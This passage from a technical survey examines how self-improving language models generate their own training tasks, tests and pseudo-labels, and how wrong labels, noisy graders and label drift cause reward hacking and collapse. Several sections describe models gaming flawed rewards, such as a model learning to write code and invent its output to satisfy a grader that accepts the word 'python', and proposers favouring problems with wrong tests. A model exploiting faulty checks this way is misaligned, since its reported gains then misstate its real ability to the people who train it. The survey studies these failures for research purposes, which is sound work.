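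               if sum(int(d) for d in str(n)) == s)
```

It also chooses the input 5. Python runs the program and returns 15, the right answer to the earlier counting problem. The system can turn this program into three kinds of task:

| Task | What the solver sees | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The program and the input 5 | 15 |
| Find an input | The program and the output 15 | Any input that gives 15, so 5 or 23 |
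| Infer the program | Some inputs with their outputs, and a message about the program | Any program that gives the right outputs, including for hidden inputs |

For the last task, the proposer takes an existing program, writes new inputs for it and adds the message. Python computes the outputs, and the solver sees only half of the input-output pairs.

Hidden inputs reveal a wrong rule only if the rule and the program give different outputs for them. If the solver sees that 1 gives 1, 2 gives 3 and 3 gives 6, it may guess the rule s(s + 1)/2. That rule matches the program up to s = 9, but for s = 10 the program returns 54 and the rule gives 55. If the hidden inputs were 4, 5 and 6, the solver would receive the full reward for the wrong rule, and adding 10 would expose the error.

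Before a program and input enter the training data, the system checks that:

- the program runs without an error and returns something
- it uses none of the packages on a list of unsafe ones
- it returns the same output on two separate runs.

Zhao and colleagues limited the last check to two runs to save computing time. A program that gave its usual result in 90% of runs and the same different result in the other 10% would still pass 82% of the time, although the stored answer would nearly always be the usual one.

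The proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed. An attempt succeeds if it matches the answer Python computed, which is the main difference from R-Zero. If all ten attempts at f(5) gave the wrong answer 21, R-Zero would treat the problem as easy, while Absolute Zero would count ten failures. The formula also favours harder tasks than R-Zero's does. The proposer earns 0.875 for a task solved in one of eight attempts and 0.5 for a task solved in half of them.

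### What running the program guarantees

Running the program guarantees that the answer matches the program's output, but not that the program does what its writer intended. If the proposer had written `range(0, 1000)`, f(5) would return 21, which is the wrong answer to "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5?"

The difference is harmless when the solver predicts an output or finds an input, because those tasks depend only on the code. It can be harmful when the solver has to infer a program, because Zhao and colleagues place no constraint on the message. If the message mentions three-digit numbers and the hidden program counts from 0, a solver that follows the message gets no reward.

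A valid task can also be pointless. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by having the proposer build new programs from earlier ones. It often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result. Other programs contained variables that revealed the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance, so the final system keeps them. The researchers suggest that the solver still learns something by reasoning towards an answer it has already been given.

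The models improved despite these flaws. Average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for a general 7B model and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code, even though none of the training tasks were ordinary mathematics problems. The variety of tasks seems to have helped. The general model scored 38.4 when it trained on all three types and 32.0 when it trained only on predicting outputs. Zhao and colleagues do not report what share of the tasks were meaningful, or how often a message matched its program.

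### VQS: programs that answer questions about images

Most questions are not about code, so a program can answer them only after something has translated them into a form it can process. A system called VQS does this for images. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, describe how it makes a training question:

1. The model converts the image into a structured record. For a photograph, the record lists objects, their attributes and how they relate to each other. For a chart, it lists the values, and for a diagram, the labelled parts and the arrows between them.
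2. A hand-written program reads the record, writes a question from a template and computes the answer. There are 70 families of templates.
3. The model rephrases the question in natural language. The answer stays the same.
4. The model checks each fact that the program used against the image, with a yes or no for each. A single "no" removes the question.

VQS also drops questions that the model can usually answer without seeing the image, and questions that the solver always or never gets right.

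Suppose a photograph shows one mug, but three of the solver's five answers are 2. A majority vote would store 2. If the record lists one mug, VQS stores 1 instead, and the solver then trains towards an answer other than its most common one.

VQS trains the model to write better records because their quality is crucial. The model describes an image four times, and each description's score is the share of its facts that the check confirms. The model then trains on the best description if it scores clearly above the average of the four. This training raised the share of correct answers from 86.8% to 96.1% in a hand check of 150 samples.

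### The human evaluation of VQS

Human raters compared three sources of answers on the same 500 questions, 125 each about photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. VQS kept a question if it passed the fact check. Majority voting kept a question if at least two of the solver's five answers agreed. A model judge picked an answer it accepted from the same five.

The percentages below come from Heakl and colleagues. The counts follow from them, and the intervals cover only sampling error.

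| Source of answers | Questions kept | Correct among those kept (95% interval) | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% (92–96) | About 359 | About 21 |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% (72–80) | About 351 | About 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% (78–85) | About 373 | About 81 |

VQS discarded more questions than the other two methods but ended up with about as many right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so its higher accuracy did not come merely from being more selective. Making the vote stricter might also have raised its accuracy, but it would have lost some of its 351 right answers.

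This is stronger evidence than most of the audits of R-Zero and VisPlay provide, because people checked the answers against the images. But the questions all fit VQS's templates, so the results are little evidence about other questions. The evaluation also covers only one round of training, so it does not show whether accuracy holds up over further rounds. However, the average benchmark score of the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, kept rising, from 3.18 points above its starting level after one round to 3.84 after three.

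### Errors that remain in VQS

Most of the remaining risk comes from misread images. The model that writes the record also checks it, so it may confirm its own mistakes. To test this, Heakl and colleagues took 1,170 facts from the model's records and added 247 false ones by changing a number or a label. The model rejected 244 of the false ones. But these errors were artificial, and the model may be more likely to accept its own.

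Four other models then checked the same facts. Among the facts that VQS's own check had accepted, at least two of the four models rejected 26.7% of the arrows in diagrams, 8.3% of the values in charts, and none of the claims that an object was present. The other models can be wrong too, so Heakl and colleagues treat these figures as warning signs rather than error rates.

The check can also miss omissions from the record. In one example, the program had to add the three highest values in a chart of spending as a share of GDP. The record stopped at 2023 and gave 4.8 for each of the last three years, so the program computed 14.4. The check caught this because the chart showed about 5.4 for those years. The chart continued to 2030, where it reached 5.9. If the record had given the right values up to 2023 but omitted the later years, the answer would have been wrong even though every fact in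 the record was true.

At every model size, at least 99% of the 437 questions still matched their programs after rephrasing. The largest model made four mistakes, all in yes-or-no comparisons where it swapped two years and so reversed the answer.

Letting the model write the programs was much riskier than using hand-written templates. When the model wrote both the question and the program, only 85.3% of the questions matched what the program computed. The answers came from running code in both cases, so the difference comes from the templates, which tie each question to its program. The solver's average score was also 1.0 point lower with the model's own programs.

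### Tests written by the model

Running code gives a weaker guarantee in Self-Questioning Language Models (Chen et al.) because the proposer writes the expected outputs for its programming tests.

Suppose the problem is to add the two largest numbers in a list. The proposer writes five tests, and four are right. The fifth uses the list 7, 7, 3 and gives the expected output as 10 instead of 14, because the proposer overlooked that the two largest numbers can be equal. A correct program passes four tests and earns 0.8. If none of the other lists has such a tie, a program that wrongly removes duplicates before adding passes all five and earns 1.

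GRPO turns even small reward differences within a group, such as this loss of 0.2, into large advantages. If three of five attempts are correct programs and the other two remove duplicates, the correct ones get an advantage of −0.82 and the others +1.22, the same as in the earlier example with a wrong pseudo-label. One wrong test out of five can therefore do as much harm as an entirely wrong reference answer.

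The proposer's reward makes this worse because it can favor problems with wrong tests. Chen and colleagues give the proposer a reward of 1 if the solver passes some but not all of the tests, and 0 otherwise. Once the solver can write a correct program, the proposer gets 0 for a problem whose five tests are all correct, but 1 if one of the five is wrong. This is an inference from the formula, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how many tests were wrong. They acknowledge that the system has no safeguard on question quality.

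Training still raised the solver's score on 123 competition programming problems from 32.0% to 39.1%, averaged over three runs. These figures are somewhat high because Chen and colleagues report the best score that each run reached in 100 steps.

Wrong tests may do limited damage, partly because a wrong program rarely produces the same wrong output that the test expects. If the fifth test had expected 500, every attempt would have failed it and the ranking would not have changed. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this argument and lists three cases where it fails: many tests are wrong, the problem is ambiguous, or the output has only two possible values. If the output is yes or no, any program that is wrong on an input will agree with a wrong test for that input.

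That system trains the test writer to produce tests that rank correct programs above incorrect ones. *Code-A1* (2026) instead rewards its test writer both for valid tests and for tests that are hard to pass. These goals conflict because a test with a wrong expected output is very hard for a correct program to pass, so a reward for difficulty alone would encourage mistakes.

### Generated environments in ReSyn

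A model can also write a program that checks answers to a whole family of problems. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write small Python environments, each of which generates random problems, states them in words and checks the answers. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained on these problems. This is not strictly self-improvement, because a stronger model writes the environments, but the checks can fail in the same way as those a model writes for its own training.

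One environment presents a grid of numbers and asks for the cheapest route from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The checking program works out the lowest cost of reaching each square in turn, and the answer here is 24. A language model can write that program more easily than it can find the best route through hundreds of grids by reasoning in words.

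But a mistake in the program can affect any problem it grades. Suppose the program did not allow moves to the right along the top row. It would still return 24 for this grid, because the route with the lowest total starts by going down. On grids where that route starts along the top, it would always reject the correct answer. The roughly 16,000 training problems come from 418 environments, so each faulty program would grade about 40 of them. These errors are systematic, and in experiments by Wilson and colleagues, systematic errors changed the direction of training far more than random ones did.

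ReSyn has Claude review each environment's code and the wording of its questions, and keeps an environment only if Claude solves fewer of its problems as the difficulty setting rises. This should remove programs that accept or reject nearly everything, but a program that is wrong only on some grids could pass both filters.

He and colleagues compared three ways of grading the answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, the solver scored 65.9 before training. After training, it scored 75.2 with checking programs, 74.9 with reference answers computed by code and 68.8 with answers that Claude had reasoned out in words. Using code clearly helped, but it hardly mattered whether the code checked answers or computed them. On a harder version of the test, the solver scored between 14.2 and 14.6 with all three methods, so the advantage of code did not carry over. The researchers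 acknowledge that some checking programs may give wrong rewards, but they do not report how many.

### Formal theorems

Formal mathematics offers the strictest check. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, represents statements as code and verifies every step of their proofs. A model can therefore write its own theorems and train on proving them without reference answers. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes two such systems: Minimo, which learns to prove theorems from scratch, and STP, which trains its proposer to write theorems that the solver can only just prove.

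If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated, but it may still be worthless. For example, "If a whole number is greater than 5 and less than 3, it is prime" has a valid proof because no number meets the conditions.

Proposers drift towards poor theorems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that over a long run, the share of their proposer's theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B" rose above 80%. Such a theorem is true if either part is true, so the proposer can make it longer and more confusing without making it false. They added a guide, a copy of the starting model that scores each theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved problem. With the guide, the share stayed close to that of the original problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes a related weakness in STP, whose theorems tend to cluster on a few topics.

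A different error occurs when a model mistranslates a problem from ordinary language into Lean. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 translated target problems and used GPT-5 mini to remove those that a translation error had made impossible to prove, which left 3,323. The solver wastes effort on an unprovable problem but is not rewarded for wrong reasoning, since no attempt can succeed. A translation that makes the problem too easy is more harmful, because the solver earns a reward for proving something other than the original problem.

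In one example from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the answer to a problem was 129, but the Lean statement claimed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. This is true but leaves out the condition that made 129 the answer. Of 314 statements with accepted proofs, 73.6% were true and not trivial, but only about 43% captured the original problem. The 43% is a rough estimate based on one person's check of 45 examples.

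The rate can be much higher. In an audit in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most of the human reviewers judged 47 of 59 Lean statements faithful to their source. A later check in Lean showed that they had wrongly approved at least one statement, which made a stronger assumption about an infinite series than its source did. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) also found added assumptions in a standard set of test problems, along with missing conditions, simplified goals and wrong number types.

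Comparing several answers can expose some bad translations. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes writing a separate Lean statement for each candidate answer and trying to prove them all. For the three-digit problem, one statement would be that the count is 15 and another that it is 21. If Lean accepts proofs of both, at least one translation must be wrong. But if both translations count from 0 to 999, only the statement for 21 has a valid proof, even though 21 is the wrong answer.

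## Controlled experiments with wrong reference answers

Running a program keeps most wrong reference answers out of the training data, but a solver that relies on majority votes trains on many of them. To measure how much harm this does, researchers take problems with known answers and deliberately introduce errors. Some models learn almost normally when 40% of the rewards are wrong, while others end up worse than they started. These results seem to conflict partly because some experiments use errors that vary at random and others use errors that repeat.

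### Random and consistent errors

A grader that errs at random might reject one correct attempt in five. Correct attempts still receive more reward than incorrect ones on average, so the errors partly cancel over many attempts. A wrong reference answer causes the same error every time, because the grader rewards any attempt that matches the wrong answer and rejects every correct one.

The harm depends on whether the solver ever gives the wrong answer. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at the earlier problem about three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 5. Two attempts arrive at 15, which is right, three let the first digit be 0 and arrive at 21, and three arrive at various other numbers. The table gives the advantage of each attempt under three possible reference answers:

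| Solver's answer | Reference answer 15 (right) | Reference answer 21 (wrong) | Reference answer 500 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, two attempts | +1.73 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 21, three attempts | −0.58 | +1.29 | 0 |
| Others, three attempts | −0.58 | −0.77 | 0 |

When the reference answer is 500, none of the eight attempts match it, so all the rewards are equal and the solver learns nothing. When the reference answer is 21, three attempts match, and the rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each matching attempt gets a normalized reward of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77, so training reinforces the error.

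A wrong majority vote is nearly always of this harmful kind, because the label is the solver's most common answer. Training also pushes the solver toward a wrong label most strongly when half the attempts match it. In a group of eight, the advantages of the matching attempts add up to 2.65 for one match, 3.87 for three and 4 for four, then fall back to 2.65 for seven. R-Zero's 3-to-7 filter therefore selects the problems on which this push is strongest.

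Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones came from its own incorrect attempts during training. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge:

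| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems could teach the model anything, but its mathematics score still rose by 11.4 points. With 90% active labels, the score fell below its starting level. Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every share, as expected from the arithmetic. But the model still gained about 10 points in mathematics with 70% active labels, which would not be expected from the arithmetic for a single problem.

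Training on the correctly labelled problems seems to explain this. When half the labels were wrong, the model's accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems at first rose about as fast as on the others, then fell behind. Wilson and colleagues likewise found that training on other problems can overturn a wrong majority answer.

Yang and colleagues used that early improvement to repair labels. Their method replaces a label with the model's majority answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and has been gaining votes. With 50% active labels, this raised the mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9. *DE-Venus* (2026) reports the same pattern, but its largest gains, 8.8 and 5.4 points, are identical to those in the earlier paper, so it probably describes the same experiment and is not an independent confirmation.

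They also trained the model on the same 800 problems with majority votes as the only labels. It scored 36.9 in mathematics, about the same as after training with 30% active wrong labels, and 57.7 on the other tests.

A wrong label does not make every reward wrong, so label accuracy can understate reward accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from *TTRL* in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because the solver's answers were so scattered that few of them matched a wrong label. About 13% of the attempts at a wrongly labelled problem got the wrong reward. In R-Zero, that share should usually be 30% or more, because R-Zero keeps a problem only if at least 30% of the votes match the label.

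### Random grading errors and the J threshold

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of how much random error GRPO can tolerate. It depends on one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct attempts that earn the reward, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect attempts that earn it. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that grades at random has a J of 0. If J is negative, incorrect attempts earn the reward more often than correct ones.

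J is also the difference between the average reward of a correct attempt and that of an incorrect one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average difference in advantage is J/σ. Suppose half the solver's attempts are correct, and the grader rewards 80% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones. Then J is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, so the difference is 1.2. With a perfect grader it would be 2, so the solver still moves in the right direction, but at 60% of the speed it would with a perfect grader.

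If p is the solver's chance of answering a problem incorrectly and η is the learning rate, the simplest form of the theory is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. When J is above zero, p shrinks toward 0, and noise affects only how long this takes. When J is zero, p does not change systematically. When J is below zero, p grows toward 1 and the solver loses what it had learned. The formula also gives no change at p = 1, because a solver that never finds the right answer produces no correct answers to reinforce.

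Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight attempts per problem. Unit tests determined whether each attempt was correct, and the researchers flipped the results at random, independently for each attempt. They ran every setting five times and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

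| J | Incorrect attempts rewarded | Correct attempts rejected | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matched the theory in every row. With J at 0.3 in both cases, rewarding incorrect attempts did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

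The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning is less well supported. No noisy run had caught up with the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 updates, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether longer runs would. Their theory also predicts that noise permanently worsens the result if training penalizes moving away from the original model, as it does in many systems.

The collapse at −0.1 is also much faster than such a small J should cause. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, its answers grew longer and ran into the length limit. Cut-off answers received no reward even if they were on the right track, which pushed the effective J even lower.

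**J with wrong labels.** The experiment flipped each reward independently, whereas a wrong pseudo-label affects all attempts at a problem in the same way. On a wrongly labelled problem, no correct attempt earns the reward, so J is zero if the label is inactive and negative if it is active. In the group of eight above, three of the six incorrect attempts match 21, so J is −0.5. Applied to each problem separately, the theory predicts that the solver gets worse on every problem with an active wrong label.

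J can still be positive across a whole batch. Suppose 63% of the labels are right, the share measured with GPT-4o in R-Zero's third round, and half the attempts match the label on every problem. Using made-up shares for the remaining attempts on the wrongly labelled problems, suppose 20% of all attempts on those problems are correct and 30% match neither the label nor the correct answer. The solver is then rewarded for 81% of its correct attempts and 30% of its incorrect ones, so J is about 0.5. With the same attempt shares, J stays positive as long as more than about 29% of the labels are right. This is roughly consistent with the results from Yang and colleagues, whose model still improved with 30% of the labels right and got worse with 10%.

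One experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe supports using J for the whole batch. It reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, which gives those questions a J of −1 and the batch a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Reversing the rewards on half the questions, which makes the batch's J zero, stopped it from learning. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although the batch's J was 0.4. J is therefore a poor guide to how much error a particular model can tolerate.

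### Gains from random and wrong rewards in 2025

At J = 0, a model should learn nothing. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported a large gain from rewards that had nothing to do with the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward:

| Attempts that earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
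| Those that match a majority vote taken before training | 27.1 |
| Those that match a wrong majority vote | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third row, they labelled the training problems by majority vote and kept only those where the vote was wrong. R-Zero's wrong labels arise in the same way. Training only on these wrong labels seemed to work almost as well as training on correct ones.

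Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. A prompt produced much of the gain without training. When the researchers made every solution begin with a sentence about using Python, the score rose to 64.4%.

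Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to a cap in GRPO on how far training can change a probability before new attempts are drawn. If the cap is 20%, a word with a 90% probability cannot reach the upper limit, because that would take it past 100%, but a word with a 10% probability reaches it at 12%. Random rewards push words up and down equally often. The cap limits both directions for the rare word but only the downward pushes for the common one, so common habits become more common. When the researchers removed the cap, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run.

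Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse. Other researchers also questioned the results for Qwen:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argued that Qwen had seen the test problems before. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, whereas Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
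- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected to the low starting scores. In their view, a trained model should at least beat what the untrained one achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputed the explanation based on the cap. Gupta and Joshi summarise its argument as saying that the cap's effect is too small, and that gains also occur in models from other families. They consider the question open.

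In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains from random rewards to the cap, but state that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In *Spurious Rewards*, their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they recommend that other studies include random or otherwise meaningless rewards as a control. Studies of self-improvement systems need this control too, since most of their results come from Qwen models. Without it, a higher score is weak evidence that the solver learned anything from the pseudo-labels.

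### The wrong labels rechecked

A simpler problem with the wrong-label result is that many of the labels were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels from Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise equivalent answers.

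To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every right answer to each problem. A program compared the supposedly wrong label with that list, and GPT-5 then looked for matches the program had missed. The researchers checked samples by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until a new sample of 100 contained no errors. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems. Omitting a right answer from a list was more serious than adding a wrong one, because an omission could leave a correct label in the data, while an addition could at worst remove a usable problem.

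They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set. Compared with the same model trained on correct labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and, on the competition problems in AIME and AMC, 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5 points on MATH-500, probably because the correct labels in their data hid part of the harm from the wrong ones.

Zhu and Kang go a little too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. Even with the cleaned wrong labels, their model did better than the untrained one when it had a single attempt per problem. But rewarding any answer in the required box worked as well or up to 5.6 points better, so the wrong labels may have taught the model little more than the format. With several attempts per problem, the model scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

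The harm would have been hard to see from the training records. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Its answers became less varied, and the average length of its solutions to AIME problems fell from 1,343 tokens (words or parts of words) to 932. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The same could happen in any system that trains on its own majority votes.

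The average loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Five modified versions of GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards, did not consistently reduce the loss when half the labels were wrong.

Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. This is surprising because a random number should rarely match any attempt, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts without a match. The rare matches may explain the drop. Zhu and Kang used groups of 16, in which a single match gets an advantage of +3.87. An attempt that matches a random number is probably a guess or a mistake, so the update strongly rewards careless work. Yang and colleagues avoided such matches by using labels the model would almost never write.

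Of these experiments, this study comes closest to training on self-generated labels, because its wrong labels were the model's own majority answers. But unlike in R-Zero, people wrote the problems, and the labels stayed fixed throughout training.

Other models may be more vulnerable to wrong labels than Qwen is in mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. A Llama model trained on mathematics and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles did worse on tests once at least half the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward was nearly the same whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests it was memorising them.

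Training on flawed data also harms larger models. Zhu and Kang corrected a set of 600 database questions in which people had made 372 errors. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original set than on the corrected one. However, these were human errors, which a model is less likely to share than errors it generated itself.

### Errors that follow a pattern

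Some errors repeat across many problems, so a model can learn them as a general habit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models with a correct grader and then with graders that had various built-in faults.

Random errors only slowed learning, and so did a fault that rejected every correct answer written in English, which Qwen avoided by answering in Chinese. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm. With a correct grader, a model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the grader also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

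The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the models trained with it stopped improving early. Another accepted errors in only one direction. It approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because every error pushed them in the same direction.

Wrong pseudo-labels could have a similar effect if the proposer keeps writing the same few types of problem, as R-Zero's proposer did in *Questioning the Questions*. For example, if the solver usually lets the first digit be 0, training would reward that mistake on hundreds of digit-counting questions. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

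When Egashira and colleagues used the correct grader for one update in ten, models that had levelled off recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the case that led to collapse, they needed it for every second update. The human-labelled problems in R-Few and D2Evo might protect those systems in the same way, depending on how many there are and how strongly the wrong labels share a pattern.

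## What happens when a system keeps training on its own answers

In the experiments with wrong reference answers, the labels stayed fixed throughout training. A self-improving model keeps generating new labels, and each update changes the model that generates them. If a wrong answer wins the vote among the model's outputs, training on that answer can make it win later votes by a larger margin.

### Early gains and sudden collapse

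Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on real problems without showing it the answers. At each update, the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each, and the most common answer to each problem served as its label for that update only. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. For comparison, they also trained the model with the true answers as labels.

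At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate on competition problems as it had been at the start. This held for all three training sets, but what happened later depended on the set. They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | Matched training on true answers, but collapsed after more than two passes through the set | Stable |
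| AIME, 1983 to 2023 | 919 | Matched training on true answers | Mixed results |
| DAPO, mostly competition problems | 17,398 | Peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed | Collapsed |

On DAPO, the 7B model peaked at about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true answers, which kept improving. With 16 problems per update, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The model had not yet seen the whole set once, so repeated problems cannot have caused the decline.

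After 1,200 updates, the model answered 1 to everything. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" followed by a boxed 1. The correct answer is 8. The training reward rose sharply as test accuracy fell, because the model's answers always matched each other, so the reward alone would have suggested a large improvement.

Theories about single problems don't fully explain this. He and colleagues' theory and a similar proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) predict that the model settles on a fixed answer to each problem, right or wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Eventually all its attempts at a problem gave the same answer, so training had nothing left to change, and accuracy stayed high.

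With thousands of new problems, an answer can also spread from one problem to another. Suppose four of the 32 attempts at a hard problem answer 1, and no other answer appears more than three times. The label is then 1. Under RLOO, the four matching attempts get an advantage of +0.90 and the other 28 get −0.13. A small number like 1 could become the label this way on many unrelated problems, and those updates would add up, like the shared signals that Wilson and colleagues describe. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the earlier collapse on DAPO, which is harder than MATH.

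Other models fail in similar ways. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on majority votes, and all except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had problems in long runs. They suggest that models specialised in mathematics are partly protected, but this protection is limited, since the 7B model that collapsed on DAPO belongs to the same specialised family.

Collapse doesn't always destroy a model's other abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after they collapsed on mathematics problems. Models trained on majority votes did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, but models trained on rewards for confidence got worse. This may be because the voting models only learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final box, leaving most of their reasoning intact. The "espionage" example shows that the damage can go further. Still, a milder collapse could help explain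 why R-Zero's solver, after ten rounds, did much better on mathematics tests than on its own training problems.

### Ways to prevent or delay collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same point.
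- **Fixed labels.** They took all the votes from the untrained model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with about the same performance.
- **Easy problems.** They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it did about as well as a model trained on true answers to the full set.

Stopping early is simple, but it requires some problems with known answers. It also sets a limit on how far self-training can go.

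The success of fixed labels suggests that the danger comes more from updating labels than from wrong labels in the original set. It also means that updating them brought little benefit. But a system that writes new problems needs new labels. R-Zero partly applies this remedy by keeping its labels fixed for the 15 updates of a round. The updated solver then labels the next set, so errors can still build up across rounds.

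The easy problems can be chosen without true answers, by taking those on which the untrained model's attempts agree most. R-Zero's filter does nearly the opposite and discards problems with high agreement. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still lead to collapse. Three passes through a third of the data take only as many updates as one pass through all of it, and the average reward on the easy problems soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from.

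*RESTRAIN* changes the reward instead. It uses all of the model's answers, not only the most common one, and penalises overconfident attempts and problems with low agreement.

### Is there a label accuracy at which R-Zero declines?

Models trained with R-Zero also improve at first and then decline, and the decline starts later in larger models. Huang and colleagues concluded that no single label accuracy marks the start of the decline, because the 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, and the 4B model peaked when only 48.8% were.

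These figures exaggerate the difference, because each model declined in the round after its peak, when its labels were less accurate. The 0.6B model got worse with 53.4% accurate labels, while the 4B model got better with 48.8% accurate labels. The 4.6-point gap has a 95% interval of about −2 to 11 if each figure comes from 500 problems. The evidence against a common threshold is much weaker than the original comparison suggests.

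The variant in which one 4B model plays both roles provides more data:

| System | Round | Label accuracy | Change in mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
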